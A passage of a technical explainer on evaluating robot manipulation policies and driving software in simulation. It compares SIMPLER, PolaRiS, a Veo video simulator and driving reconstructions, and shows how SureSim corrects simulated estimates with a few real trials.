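| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
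| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The simulated success rates are usually too low, sometimes by a lot. Octo-Base succeeded in 35% of the real "move near" trials but only 4.2% of the simulated ones. The simulation is much better at ranking policies. Over these two tasks and a third, opening and closing drawers, the correlation between real and simulated success averaged 0.92. For a common shortcut, comparing a policy's chosen movements with those in held-out recordings, the correlation with real success averaged only 0.31.

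Li and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each ranking mistake by the gap in real success between the two policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds very little to it. With R for real success rates and N for the number of policies,

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. On the can task, the simulator puts the fully trained RT-1 first, although two other policies did better in reality. The largest real gaps among the wrongly ordered pairs are 6.7 points for each of the two RT-1 versions and 5.4 for RT-2-X. The other three policies are in the right order, so the MMRV is (6.7 + 6.7 + 5.4)/6, or about 3 points. With 75 trials, a real gap of 6.7 points could easily be chance, so the simulator may not have made a mistake at all.

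The policies differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Without the two weakest, the correlation on the can task falls from 0.98 to 0.62, though it hardly changes on the other two tasks. A developer usually wants to compare two good versions of one policy, and four policies are too few to show how well SIMPLER works for that.

The team tested distribution shifts more directly by changing the background, lighting, clutter, table surface and camera position for two versions of RT-1, both in simulation and in a real room. A patterned table lowered success by an average of 25% in reality and 24% in simulation, while a new plain colour lowered it by 4% in reality and 2% in simulation. Simulation also suggested that Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's own arm. To check this, the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance fell more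 than RT-1-X's.

A partly realistic simulation can predict real success less accurately than one with no visual matching. In a test with three policies on the drawer task, real and simulated success differed by an average of 27 points with no visual matching and 14 points with full matching. The difference rose to 33 points when the team matched the drawers and the robot but kept the simulated background. They suspect that policies react badly to scenes whose parts look inconsistent with each other.

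SIMPLER's flat background works only with a fixed camera. Many newer robots also have a wrist camera that moves with the hand, so the background has to look right from every angle.

### Rooms rebuilt from video

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by reconstructing the whole scene. A user films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a scene made of soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. The splats are used to render the images, and a mesh computed from them gives the physics program the positions of the surfaces. An image-to-3D generator makes the movable objects from a few photographs and fills in any sides the photographs don't show. A new scene takes under 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

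The team built simulated copies of six real scenes, each with its own task, such as stacking blocks or putting tape in a container. They ran each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the copy, giving partial credit for partly finished tasks. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

These correlations are less certain than they look, because the team compared at most five policies. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. The agreement across six scenes makes a very low correlation unlikely, but the scenes aren't six independent tests, because the same few policies appear in all of them.

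The correlation was also too low to rank the policies accurately until the team collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and briefly retrained every policy on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% real data. Too much retraining made the correlation worse. The retraining seems to teach a policy to ignore small flaws in the pictures, such as missing shadows between objects. But if the original policy is sensitive to real shadows, the retrained copy might not be, and the simulated test would then miss that weakness.

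To find out whether the pictures or the physics caused the original mismatch, Jain and colleagues swapped them one at a time on a real robot. When the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands, with the simulated arm copying the real arm's movements, performance fell by about 25%. Performance didn't fall when the policy received real images and the real arm moved as the simulated arm would have. The experiment covered only one policy and three tasks, and the study's main tasks involve rigid objects, so physics may matter more for cloth or liquids.

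A simulator also needs tasks that separate good policies from poor ones. The team trained the same policies for LIBERO, a popular benchmark of hand-built simulated scenes, and nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95%. In the real scenes, their performance ranged from poor to good.

### Generated video as a simulator

A video generator can replace both the 3D scene and the physics program. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Veo 2, further trained on recordings of robots. The generator takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and the policy's chosen movements, and produces the images that should follow. The policy then chooses its next movements based on those images. Nobody has to scan the room, because the first frame comes from the real cameras.

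The Google DeepMind team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including the tests under changed conditions, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. Rankings of the eight versions based on the generated videos were accurate, but the success rates estimated from the videos were too low, as estimates mostly were in SIMPLER.

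To test changed conditions, the team edited the first frame with an image generator. They added a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then set up the same scenes in reality. For the policy that did best under ordinary conditions, the videos correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though it is based on only a handful of conditions. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

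Researchers can also use generated video to explore situations too dangerous to set up. In one video, a robot told to close a laptop did so without first removing the scissors lying on it. In another, it reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

The generator has no separate record of which objects are in the scene. In one example, a new object appeared while the robot was handling another. Each test also lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the results. Jain and colleagues had much less success with Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, whose scores had an MMRV of 0.22. Much of the difference may come from the generators and how much robot data they trained on, but Jain and colleagues' scenes were also more varied.

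### The same driving software on real and rebuilt roads

Driving should be easier to simulate in one respect, because a car rarely touches other objects. Developers can also replay a recorded drive in a reconstruction of the scene and check whether the software responds as it did to the original video.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this with 14 sequences from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The driving model UniAD detected objects about as well in the reconstructed images as in the real ones. For another model, VAD, the detection scores differed by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The planned paths were similarly accurate on both.

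This is an open-loop test, in which the camera follows the recorded route whatever the software decides, so the reconstruction only has to reproduce the views it was built from. If the software swerves in a closed-loop test, the camera moves to a position where nobody took a picture. *UniSim* (2023) measured part of this problem by shifting the camera sideways into another lane. A perception model trained on real data responded to rendered images more like real ones when they came from UniSim than when they came from rival methods. UniSim's advantage was largest after the lane shift, so a replay test alone would make the weaker methods look better than they are.

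*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) made a more complete comparison by letting errors build up. It ran the same onboard software on real roads and in reconstructed scenes, then measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real car's path. The 50 clips showed either the car following another vehicle, over an average of 110 m, or another vehicle cutting in, over an average of 180 m.

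The traffic and vehicle simulators can cause drift, as can the rendered images. As a control, the team removed the effect of the images by giving the planning software adjusted versions of what the car had detected on the real road. This isolates the effect of rendering, as the unedited reconstructions do in LANCE. The team concluded that the rendered images were good enough to replace the adjusted real detections. That conclusion applies to ordinary traffic near the recorded path, not to a skid or an emergency swerve.

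*Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a scenario for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and uses Gaussian splatting to make the images. In a test based on one real urban drive, a camera-based driving model's behavior matched its real-world behavior more closely in Cam2Sim's simulation than in an ordinary one. This result shows that the method can work, but one drive is too few to show how often it does.

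Researchers can avoid simulating a car's physics by driving a real car and adding only the hazard by computer. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) did this by inserting virtual obstacles into the car's camera images. It then compared each virtual obstacle with a real one of the same type, in the same place and with the same planned route. One of its driving systems stopped without a collision in both cases, although its path differed slightly. A test of whether the car stops can therefore be accurate even if it doesn't reproduce the car's exact path.

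Failures are harder to reproduce. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared a small physical vehicle with its digital copy on indoor courses, along with setups that mix real and virtual parts. Using two kinds of driving software, the study found conditions in which a failure in one type of test didn't occur in another. These mismatches matter more than average agreement when a test is meant to find crashes. If software drives safely in 99% of situations, a simulator in which it never crashes would agree with reality 99% of the time and still miss every crash.

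### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated success rates are often wrong even when the ranking is right, but a small number of real trials can measure the error and correct it. Write Y for the score of a real trial and f for the score of its simulated copy. A tester runs n trials both ways and N further trials only in simulation. The prediction-powered estimate of the real average is

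estimate = (1/N) · Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score over the N simulated trials, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated scores in the n pairs. If the simulator's scores average 20 points too low, the second term adds those 20 points back. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, if both sets of trials are random samples of the same situations.

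A bad simulator still makes the estimate less precise. When the two sets are independent, its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The real trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n. More simulation shrinks only the first term, so even unlimited simulation helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). With σ for standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between real and simulated scores, this requires

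ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, calling the method SureSim. The first policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the team tested it on many other objects. The second policy, π0, had learned to put seven kinds of object into a box. The table applies the formulas to the team's averages for 60 pairs, with 700 further simulations for the first policy and 2,100 for the second. Scores include partial credit.

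| | Tomato policy, new objects | π0, three easy positions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ within pairs | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 24.6% | 98.3% |
| Average simulated score, paired | 18.8% | 93.2% |
| Average simulated score, further trials | 17.4% | 92.8% |
| Corrected estimate | 23.2% | 97.9% |
| Var(Y) | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| Var(Y − f) | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Typical error, real trials only | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |
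| Typical error, corrected estimate | 3.0–3.3 points | 2.2–2.3 points |

The ranges in the last row allow for any possible spread in the simulated scores. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed the mean times one minus the mean.

For the tomato policy, the estimate is 17.4 + (24.6 − 18.8) = 23.2%. Simulation reduces the typical error by at least a fifth. Without it, the tester would need about 94 real objects instead of 60 to reach an error of 3.3 percentage points. Badithela and colleagues report a smaller saving, just over 25% of the real trials, because they use more cautious confidence intervals that are valid for small samples.

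For π0 in the easy positions, simulation makes the estimate worse, so it is better to ignore the simulator. The difference between real and simulated scores has about twice the variance of the real scores, so the tester would need about 124 pairs to match the precision of 60 real trials. Although the simulator's average is only 5 points too low, it doesn't predict which trials will fail. The policy almost always succeeds, so a failure in simulation mostly adds noise.

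SIMPLER's correlation of 0.92 compares the average scores of different policies, while ρ compares individual trials of one policy, so the 0.92 doesn't show whether simulation would help in this way. A simulator can rank policies well because some are much better than others, and still fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop. Chance also lowers ρ, since a robot may act differently in two trials from the same position. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues averaged each simulated score over 20 nearby starting positions and used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs.

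### The cost of pairing

To form a pair, the tester needs a faithful copy of the real scene, which brings back the work of scanning. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single picture. They scaled the models to the objects' real dimensions, scanned the background, copied the robot's gripper and aligned the cameras. The back of each object had to be guessed from the picture, and any error there can increase Var(Y − f) and therefore the number of real trials needed.

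The further simulations need many more 3D models, which should represent the same population as the real objects. No large collection of real objects with matching models exists, so the team took more than 2,100 models from a public collection and removed types that had no real counterpart. In another test of π0, which included a fourth, harder position, the average simulated score was 82.0% on the paired objects and 77.2% on the collection. The correction lowered the real average of 82.5% to an estimate of 77.7%. If the models in the collection are harder to pick up than the real objects, that estimate is too low, and the formula can't detect this.

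The amount of work depends on what varies between trials. If only the position of a mug changes, one scanned room and one model of the mug are enough for any number of paired trials. If every trial takes place in a different kitchen, each kitchen needs its own reconstruction. The *PolaRiS* method takes up to 20 minutes of work per scene, so 60 kitchens would take up to 20 hours, in addition to the real trials.

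Generated video could make pairing much easier, because it needs only the real trial's first frame to start. The Veo simulator's low success rates wouldn't rule it out, since the paired difference corrects a constant error. But objects that appear from nowhere would make the differences vary more from trial to trial, and the correction can't remove that variation. A tester could check how much this matters by running a few dozen pairs and comparing Var(Y − f) with Var(Y) before running thousands of simulated trials.
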